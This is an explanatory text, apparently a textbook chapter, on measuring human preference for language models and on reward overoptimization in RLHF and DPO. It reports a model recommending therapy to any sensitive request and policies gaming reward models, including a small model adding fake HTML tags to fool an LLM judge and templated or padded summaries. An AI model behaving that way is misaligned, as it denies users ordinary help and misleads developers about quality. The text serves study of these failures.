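| Rating gap | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

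When Scale AI's leaderboard opened in September 2025, GPT-5 Chat was first with 1,113 points and Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1,094. The 19-point gap means GPT-5 Chat would win about 53% of comparisons between the two.

Leaderboards use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in their ratings. They draw many random samples from the votes, with replacement, recompute the ratings each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. In November 2025 Arena began showing a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. This rule is cautious because, for two independent ratings with equally wide intervals, a difference of about 1.4 times one margin of error is statistically significant, but the intervals stop overlapping only at twice the margin.

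Ranking models on a single scale can also put them in the wrong order. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that a model that beats every other model head to head may not come first in a Bradley-Terry ranking. Adding near-copies of one model can also change the order of the others.

### How many prompts a test needs

For a win rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

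1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the new model wins 55% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about 52% to 58%. The new model is probably better, but its lead could range from slight to substantial. Near 50%, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 prompts and a margin of 1 point about 9,600, because halving the margin requires four times the data.

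Several opinions on one prompt provide less information than the same number spread across different prompts. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and neither model is ahead overall. The correlation between their choices is then 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. With four raters on each of 500 prompts, the 2,000 choices estimate the win rate only as precisely as about 840 choices on separate prompts. This supports the usual practice of both OpenAI teams, which was to have one rater per comparison. Extra raters do make individual judgments more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater. Repeated votes from one person can also be correlated, but Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check for this because the Compar:IA data do not identify users.

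Raters also make mistakes. If a rater picks the wrong answer with probability e, whichever model wrote it, a true preference p appears as

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If the true preference p is 70% and the error rate e is 25%, the measured win rate is 0.525 + 0.075 = 60%. More prompts won't move this figure back to 70%, but they will show more clearly that the model is ahead, because random mistakes shrink a lead without reversing it. A developer who knows e can calculate p from the measured win rate. In this example the correction doubles the margin of error, so estimating p to within 2 points takes around 9,000 prompts.

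Rater mistakes that consistently favor one model are worse than random ones because adding prompts doesn't correct them. Suppose model A deserves to win on 45% of prompts, but raters also choose it on a quarter of the others because its answers are longer. Its measured win rate is 45% + 0.25 × 55%, or about 59%. With 100,000 prompts, the margin of error would be only 0.3 percentage points, but the worse model would still appear better.

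### Rater agreement and the limit on accuracy

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. A reward model's accuracy could exceed these rates, because the model can learn the typical preference, which may predict a rater's choice better than another single rater does.

If raters choose independently and each has the same probability q of choosing the more popular answer on every pair, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 72.6% when q is 83.6%. A reward model that always picked the more popular answer would then match a single rater 83.6% of the time. Raters would also agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, in the right proportion. In that case the best possible accuracy is only 72.6%, because no model can predict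 a random choice. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give limits between these two. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models on familiar raters could therefore be anywhere from almost at the limit to 11 points below it.

In Stiennon and colleagues' data, raters comparing pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. The combined choice of several other raters predicted a rater's choice better, matching it 74.4% of the time. The larger reward model matched a rater's choice 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater did, but that difference is within the margin of error.

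Agreement also depends on what people are comparing. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs. So the higher figure for InstructGPT's second group doesn't prove that they were better raters. Not all disagreement is a matter of taste. The summarization researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with their usual 73%. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, though it can also make people conform.

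### Length and formatting

In the 2020 summarization study, raters compared model summaries with ones written by Reddit users. They preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. This was early evidence that feedback could matter more than size, but the policies trained with feedback had also learned to write longer summaries.

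To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression to the raters' choices:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + c × log(length of A / length of B),

where a and b are the strengths of the two models and c is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives an estimate of the preference between summaries of the same length. The correction lowered the feedback models' win rate by about 5 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy still beat the Reddit users' summaries about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models. The estimate is fairly credible because the reference summaries were all 24 to 48 tokens long, so there was plenty of overlap in length. If one model's answers were always twice as long as the other's, the regression would have to guess how they would compare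 at equal length.

In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended this method to chatbots in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* and called it style control. They expanded the Bradley-Terry regression to include differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI also found that length had a large effect. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Its users also seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suspects that users mistake the delay for careful thought.

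Zilinskas and colleagues measured more features. An answer's odds of winning were 19% higher when it used one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer, enough to turn an even contest into 54–46. The effect fell to 11% when they also controlled for length and language. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%. Together, the adjustments moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live Compar:IA site has its own version of style control. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

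It is less clear whether the adjusted ranking is better. Bold text may sway people who would otherwise have chosen the other answer, or better models may organize their answers better. A longer summary may be padded, or it may cover more of the post. Style control removes the effect of length in both cases. Zilinskas and colleagues checked their rankings against seven tests of capability that don't use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched each one slightly less well than the raw ranking, although each difference could be due to chance. They recommend publishing both rankings and say that separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes an answer's presentation but not its content.

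For a developer, a large drop after style control is still a warning that the policy may have learned to please raters with length or formatting. A small drop provides only limited reassurance, because the regression adjusts only for features someone chose to measure. It would not detect a policy that wins by sounding confident when it is wrong.

### Averages that hide disagreement

An average win rate can hide a dissatisfied group, just as a reward model's average accuracy can. If 80% of users prefer the new model 70% of the time and the remaining 20% prefer it only 20% of the time, its overall win rate is still 60%.

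Petrova and colleagues looked for such differences by age, ethnicity and politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Ranks exaggerate these differences somewhat, because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a small change in votes can move them several places. The researchers work at Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits if developers decide they need representative samples.

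Other comparisons show less disagreement. In *Creativity Benchmark*, DeepSeek and Claude models were near the top for both men and women. The results for non-binary people looked very different, but they came from only 128 responses, and the paper attributes the extremes to noise. Even if all 128 responses had compared the same two models, the margin of error would have been almost 9 percentage points. To measure a small group's preferences, a developer has to recruit enough people from that group, however large the whole test is.

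Khalaf and colleagues give an invented example in which pooling votes hides a conflict. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 in 80% of comparisons, and Spanish speakers prefer model 3 in 80%. With equal numbers of votes from each group, the models appear tied, although hardly anyone is indifferent. The researchers propose choosing a mix of models that maximizes the worst-served group's win rate. They divided Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. A method that pooled all the votes selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while theirs divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

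A developer who has to release one model can at least report the lowest group win rate alongside the average. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an average may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority, and that developers might give that group's raters more weight. A larger sample can't settle how much weight to give them, because that is a decision about whose preferences should count.

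### Public preference tests in 2026

Leading laboratories' models now get public scores from votes collected outside the laboratories. Arena added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to its text leaderboard on September 11, 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks later. Arena's April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Arena at first labels the scores of privately tested models "preliminary", and it removes votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

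These ratings cover many more prompts than a laboratory's own raters could judge, but the voters choose the prompts and follow no common instructions. So a developer still needs a test designed to check whether a new policy follows the company's guidelines.

Votes on single answers are also less suitable for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In June 2026 Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signs of satisfaction, such as whether people download the files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These measures also need testing. One of them originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned none. In September Arena changed the formula to count every turn it can judge, including those the model gets right the first time.

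## When reward rises and human preference falls

A policy's average reward usually goes up during training. Users may still get worse answers, for two reasons. The policy may have learned what to write only for its training prompts, or the reward model may misjudge the new kinds of answer that the policy has learned to write. If we could measure true quality on the same scale as reward, the shortfall would split into two parts:

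training reward − true quality = (training reward − held-out reward) + (held-out reward − true quality).

Held-out reward is the reward model's average score for the policy's answers to held-out prompts, and true quality is how good those answers actually are. The left-hand bracket is the generalization gap, which developers can measure using only new prompts. Measuring the reward error, the right-hand bracket, requires another judge of quality, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on new prompts as on old ones.

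*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained against it could apologize on every training and held-out prompt, so its generalization gap would be close to zero, as with the policy that learned to write long summaries.

Checking the reward model before training may not reveal the error either. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple case in which the reward model is wrong only about rare answers. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers are bad. Good answers should score 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model gives the bad ones +1. In a sample of 1,000 answers from the starting policy, it would be wrong about one on average. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the one-point lead that bad answers get from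 the reward model multiplies their odds by about 22,000, from 1 to 999 to about 22 to 1, so roughly 96% of the trained policy's answers are bad. With β = 1, only 0.3% would be. The harm depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward model's score as well as on how often the reward model is wrong.

### Bad summaries and needless therapy

Stiennon and colleagues tested for this effect in their 2020 summarization project. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, the raters' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with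 the raters' preferences.

The summaries from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 show the problem clearly. For a post by a 28-year-old who would like to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a complaint about his fitness progress and a plea for a change of policy. Its summaries of a post about a colleague watching Netflix and another with questions about old scars follow the same template, which could fit almost any post. All three contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea for change, though they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

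The project's final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model could detect changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it preferred the original 97.2% of the time. It was weaker at judging length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

The reward model was also less accurate on the trained policy's summaries, matching raters on about 62% of pairs, down from about 71% for pairs from a supervised model. Some of that drop probably reflects harder comparisons, since the combined choice of several raters also predicted a single rater's choice less well, although that estimate comes from a small sample. ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, did worse. Its agreement with raters fell from about 57% to 50%, which is no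 better than guessing. Selecting summaries by ROUGE score also led to an earlier and lower peak in quality than selecting them with a reward model, so using a fixed formula does not prevent overoptimization.

Anthropic had a different version of this problem in 2022 while training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. To collect data on harmlessness, it asked raters to provoke harmful responses and pick the more harmful of two. The comparisons therefore included many responses to avoid but few thoughtful answers to risky requests. Many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

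On held-out prompts, the policy's harmlessness score was at the upper end of the scores that the reward model gave to answers in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score was well within the usual range. The high harmlessness score suggested a problem, because the reward model had been trained on few comparisons between answers that scored so high and was close to extrapolating. The reward model wasn't exactly wrong about harmlessness, since a suggestion to see a therapist seldom hurts anyone, but the harmlessness score didn't measure whether the answer was useful. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

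### Replacing raters with a gold reward model

Tracing the full rise and fall with human raters would be very expensive, because each point on the curve needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold score as a stand-in for the answers' true quality.

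The experiments used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score over the starting policy closely followed two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

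| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score, R(d) | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

The last three rows follow from the first with a little calculus. For reinforcement learning, the slope of R(d) is

α − β log d − β.

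The derivative is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gain peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd*. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times d*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration, the gold gain peaks at 3.1 when d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. It falls to 2.0 by d = 20 and to zero at d = 28. Proxy scores in these experiments eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so between d = 10.3 and d = 20 the proxy reward would nearly double while the gold gain fell by a third. The peak is sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20 and raises the maximum gain to 5.0.

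In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, while α stayed nearly constant, so the researchers could predict the peak for a given size. More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the pattern was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes through the same data made no difference, but four times as much data helped substantially.

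The larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar, although the larger policy started out better and gained less. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula fairly, choosing it using data up to n = 1,000 and then checking its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues also extended this formula to several feedback rounds, which the next section discusses.

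The main weakness of the design is the gold model. It makes no random mistakes, and because it shares an architecture with the proxies, its errors may resemble theirs more than a person's would. The experiment also can't show when raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The 2020 summarization curve, which was measured with real raters, has the same general shape, so the rise and fall isn't an artifact of the simulation. The size of the effect could still be quite different with real raters.

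### Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues discuss their results using four versions of the law that Manheim and Garrabrant had classified earlier.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in a score. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality, because high scores come from lucky errors as much as from real quality. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why gold scores fell.

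Extremal Goodhart can make human preference fall while reward rises. It occurs when optimization moves the policy outside the range in which the score was a good guide. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may treat length as good without limit, and the policy will keep adding text long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this effect is mainly responsible for the decline, and so for β. They attribute the improvement with larger proxy reward models to greater robustness to unfamiliar answers.

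Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization increases a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. The reward model learns to favor length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the experiments, this would look much like the effect of noise, with proxy scores rising faster than gold scores.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

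These explanations are interpretations of the curves, since the experiments did not isolate each cause. The distinction still matters when buying data, because more comparisons of familiar answers reduce regressional errors but do little to reduce extremal ones.

### Overoptimization in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on the Reddit summarization data with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers instead of widening it indefinitely, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. For each method, they used three model sizes and seven strengths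 of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those the Reddit users had written.

With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the constraint was weak, the policy often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A length penalty changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the fall.

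Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to training comparisons that cover only a handful of answers to each prompt. Many different policies fit these comparisons equally well, including some that give high probability to strange answers nobody compared. Among models of the same size, how accurately a policy distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones had no visible relationship to its win rate.

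Policy size mattered here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so making the policy larger improves both. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the DPO win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than any particular equation.

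### Larger reward models and more data

Recent studies have found that larger reward models help, but they cast doubt on using accuracy to choose between them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. The smaller judges were trained on the gold model's choices. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The policies were trained with a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs for the judge to compare.

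The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on held-out pairs of human-written stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. By the gold model's standard, the policy at its peak would beat the final version about 85% of the time. The best policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached 961.

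An untrained reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 60% of the story pairs, compared with 83% for the trained judge, but the untrained judge's policy finished slightly ahead, at 542. The policies had not been trained on the prompts used for these ratings, so the decline appeared on held-out prompts once a different model scored the answers.

Making verdict-only judges larger kept helping, even at 14 billion parameters, well above the policy's 4 billion. Their advantage over reasoning judges is less certain. The two types were trained differently, and the gold model was also a verdict-only judge from the same model family, so it may share some of the verdict-only judges' errors. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

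Learning can also be slow with an accurate reward model, because accuracy measures only whether the model ranks answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores. Within a fixed training budget, a less accurate reward model that spreads the scores out more can produce a better policy. In some cases, the policy improved more slowly when trained on the true reward than on a proxy.

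More comparisons help, with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as picking the best answer from a large pool using limited information. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that an answer in the pool suits a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, the data no longer contain enough information to justify moving further.

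To test the formula, they trained proxies on M comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well, but the square root of M fitted much worse. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Under the theory, K should also grow with log M, so 500 times as much data would justify raising K by about 6 nats.

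Developers can't copy that figure directly into a reinforcement learning run. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers the starting policy had already generated, rather than training a policy that could produce new kinds of answer. Their result is more useful as a warning that a much larger dataset of the same kind may support only slightly more optimization.

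### Early stopping and the KL penalty

If quality rises and then falls, developers can stop training at the peak, but they need a way to detect it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch, reward and KL divergence, do not show when quality starts to fall. Reward is still rising at that point, and KL divergence may still be within its limit. Developers need to evaluate saved checkpoints with a different signal, often enough to catch the peak. Testing only the final policy would have missed the 803-point version of the story writer.

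A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked no better than stopping training early. Policies with the same KL divergence had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without improving the answers, which made the proxy more misleading.

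A KL divergence from the starting policy that is safe for one model may be too large for another, so a limit that worked for one model needs retesting on the next. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a method that rewards variety in the policy's answers instead of penalizing distance from the starting policy. With this method, Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at a similar KL divergence. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable at the largest size.

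In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate without tying it to its starting point. They reason that a reward is probably wrong if it jumps when the answer barely changes. They penalize steep gradients during training, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. A related method, reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the original policy with the current one as the point from which distance is measured.

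On Reddit summaries, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold model. No strength of the ordinary penalty did as well. But the strongest of the four models tested stayed at about 82% with or without resets. In a test on general instructions, the gradient penalty gave a 3-billion-parameter model a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. But GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results in that test, so learning any bias it has would count as an improvement.

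The experiment with grade-school math problems is more convincing because the answers can be checked. During training, a small LLM judge with access to the correct answers scored the policy's solutions. A program then checked the policy's answers to test problems.

| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Correct on test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| LLM judge, no penalty | 1.9% |
| LLM judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
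| LLM judge, gradient penalty | 67.8% |
| Program checks the answer, no penalty | 72.9% |

When trained on the judge's scores without a penalty, the model lost almost all of its ability to answer correctly. The last row shows that the model could learn the task from a reliable reward, so the failure came from the judge's scoring. In a parallel run with a smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The smaller model had started adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores.

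Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty misses some errors, because a reward can also be wrong over a broad, smooth region. For example, a reward model that gives slightly more credit for every extra sentence might have no sharp peak to avoid.

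## How a further round of feedback changes the reward model and policy

Stopping early or adding a penalty limits how far a policy exploits the reward model's errors, but the errors remain. A further round of feedback is meant to correct them, using comparisons of the newly trained policy's answers.

### Why the reward model needs new answers

Suppose raters prefer summaries of around 50 words. The starting policy writes 20 to 40 words, so in the first batch of comparisons the longer summary usually wins, and the reward model learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the policy's summaries to 70 to 90 words. When raters compare two of these summaries, the shorter one usually wins, a pattern the reward model couldn't have learned from the first batch.

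Researchers call this change in the answers "distribution shift." According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers may not lead to the best policy. If a reward model can't represent raters' preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that best predicts them on the answers in the data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would predict better. With limited data, even a very flexible reward model has this problem.

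In 2022, Anthropic's researchers found signs that their helpfulness reward model was poorly calibrated at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if its scores correctly predict how often raters will prefer one answer to another. Raters should choose an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time, for example. The model did well on this test overall, but its accuracy fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold and then raised that threshold. This doesn't prove poor calibration, since two very good answers have similar scores and are hard for anyone to tell apart. Stronger evidence came from raters' comparisons of policies saved during training, which didn't match the win rates that the scores predicted. The researchers blamed a lack of data at high scores, so they collected more using their best policy, which training had pushed toward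 high-scoring answers.

The new comparisons were harder to predict than the old ones. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all the data, matched raters' choices on 74% of pairs from the early models and 67% of pairs from the later policies. The reward model may therefore learn less from each new comparison, although the new data covers the kind of answers the later policies give.

### One round, step by step

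Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the process as an algorithm. Each round has seven steps:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Ask raters which answer is better.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data, from the same starting point every time.
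5. Combine the new reward model with the earlier ones.
6. Choose the policy's starting point.
7. Train the policy against the combined reward.

The algorithm leaves open how to combine the data and the reward models, and where to start the policy.

Training on only the newest comparisons takes less compute and focuses on what the policy writes now, but the reward model can lose what it learned in earlier rounds. In the example above, it would be trained only on summaries of 70 to 90 words and would learn that shorter is better. A policy trained against it might then write summaries of only a few words. Pooling all the comparisons shows that the preference must reverse somewhere between 40 and 70 words. If the next policy writes summaries in that range, another round can locate the turning point.

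Pooling works only if the reward model can represent such a reversal. A model that could only add or subtract a fixed amount per word would average the two batches and might give length no weight. Pooling also takes more computation. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, four rounds train reward models on 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 examples in total, instead of 4,000. Developers can keep the training set at 1,000 by sampling from every round, but by round four an equal split would use only 250 of the 1,000 new comparisons.

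The simplest choice of reward is the newest reward model's score alone. If that model was trained on pooled data, it already has the information from earlier rounds. However, the policy can exploit any error peculiar to that one model. Averaging the scores of several models, called an ensemble, reduces such errors, but the older models also bring back mistakes that the new data corrected. For example, if the old model gives a padded summary 3 points, the new one gives it −1, and both give a concise summary 0, the padded summary has the higher average, 1 point to 0.

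Taking the lowest score instead of the average would favor the concise summary. The risk is that one model's mistaken low score is enough to give a good kind of answer a low score overall. Developers also have to put the models on a common scale first, because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary. With either kind of ensemble, they have to run every reward model on every answer. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single model. That model's scores may differ from the average of the original models' scores, and the original models' mistakes can still carry over.

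Restarting the policy from the supervised model discards both the flaws and the useful training from earlier rounds, so the developers must do a full reinforcement learning run each time. Anthropic did this in 2022, training a new policy in every round. Continuing from the last policy saves that work but can make the policy's flaws permanent. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers, and if the policy has almost stopped writing concise summaries, a corrected reward model will rarely receive one to score. If the developers also measure the KL penalty from each round's starting point, the policy can drift further from the supervised model every round.

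Wolf and colleagues also test a compromise, which sets the policy's new starting parameters to

(1 − η) × (last round's starting parameters) + η × (last round's trained parameters).

With η = 1 the policy continues from where it stopped, and with η = 0 it always restarts from the supervised model. Values in between weaken a bad habit but may not remove it. In the simulations, pooling the data and restarting the policy was the most reliable combination.

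### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their single-round law to predict what several rounds would achieve, though they didn't run the experiment. For reinforcement learning, the law puts the gain in gold score at d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Now split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Every round covers a distance of d/k and adds

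(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the k rounds together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of 3.1 and four rounds give 7.3. The gain from a single round peaks at about this distance, so training longer against the same reward model would add almost nothing. Using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gain, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 2.1 points. New rounds leave α unchanged, so in this model they don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

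The prediction assumes α and β stay constant, which requires each new reward model to guide the improved policy as well as the first one guided the supervised model. Anthropic's drop in accuracy from 74% to 67% suggests this assumption is optimistic. If α fell by 0.1 after each round, the four rounds would give 5.8 instead of 7.3.

Gao and colleagues also assume that the distances add up, because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in their runs. This is reasonable if every round pushes the policy in about the same direction. But a new round is meant to correct mistakes. If it undoes the padding that the last round encouraged, the policy moves partly back toward its starting point.

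The formula can't hold for very many rounds. It predicts a gain of 23.8 from 1,000 tiny rounds because it applies the single-round law at very short distances, where that law is unreliable. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they didn't determine.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round violates the assumptions, because the final policy is trained in a single run against the last reward model. Earlier rounds help by making that reward model more accurate, so the single-round law with a smaller β describes the result better. The formula doesn't give the number of comparisons needed to lower β by a given amount.

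### Continuous and batched collection

If shorter rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy, developers might collect comparisons continuously while the policy trains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their largest summarization runs used 60,000 human labels and 2 million samples from the policy. They trained a reward model before they began training the policy, then retrained it 19 times while the policy trained. Each time, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far, which limited overfitting.

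The team had to collect 44% of the labels planned for the training period by the time the policy was a quarter of the way through training, and 75% by halfway. Training paused whenever the raters fell behind this schedule. The raters also compared the current policy's answers with the original model's to measure progress, and the team added those labels to the reward model's training data.

Ziegler and colleagues found the system hard to build and debug. Data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran together, so a bug in one could break the whole run. They often had to switch to a separate reward-model run to find a problem, then switch back.

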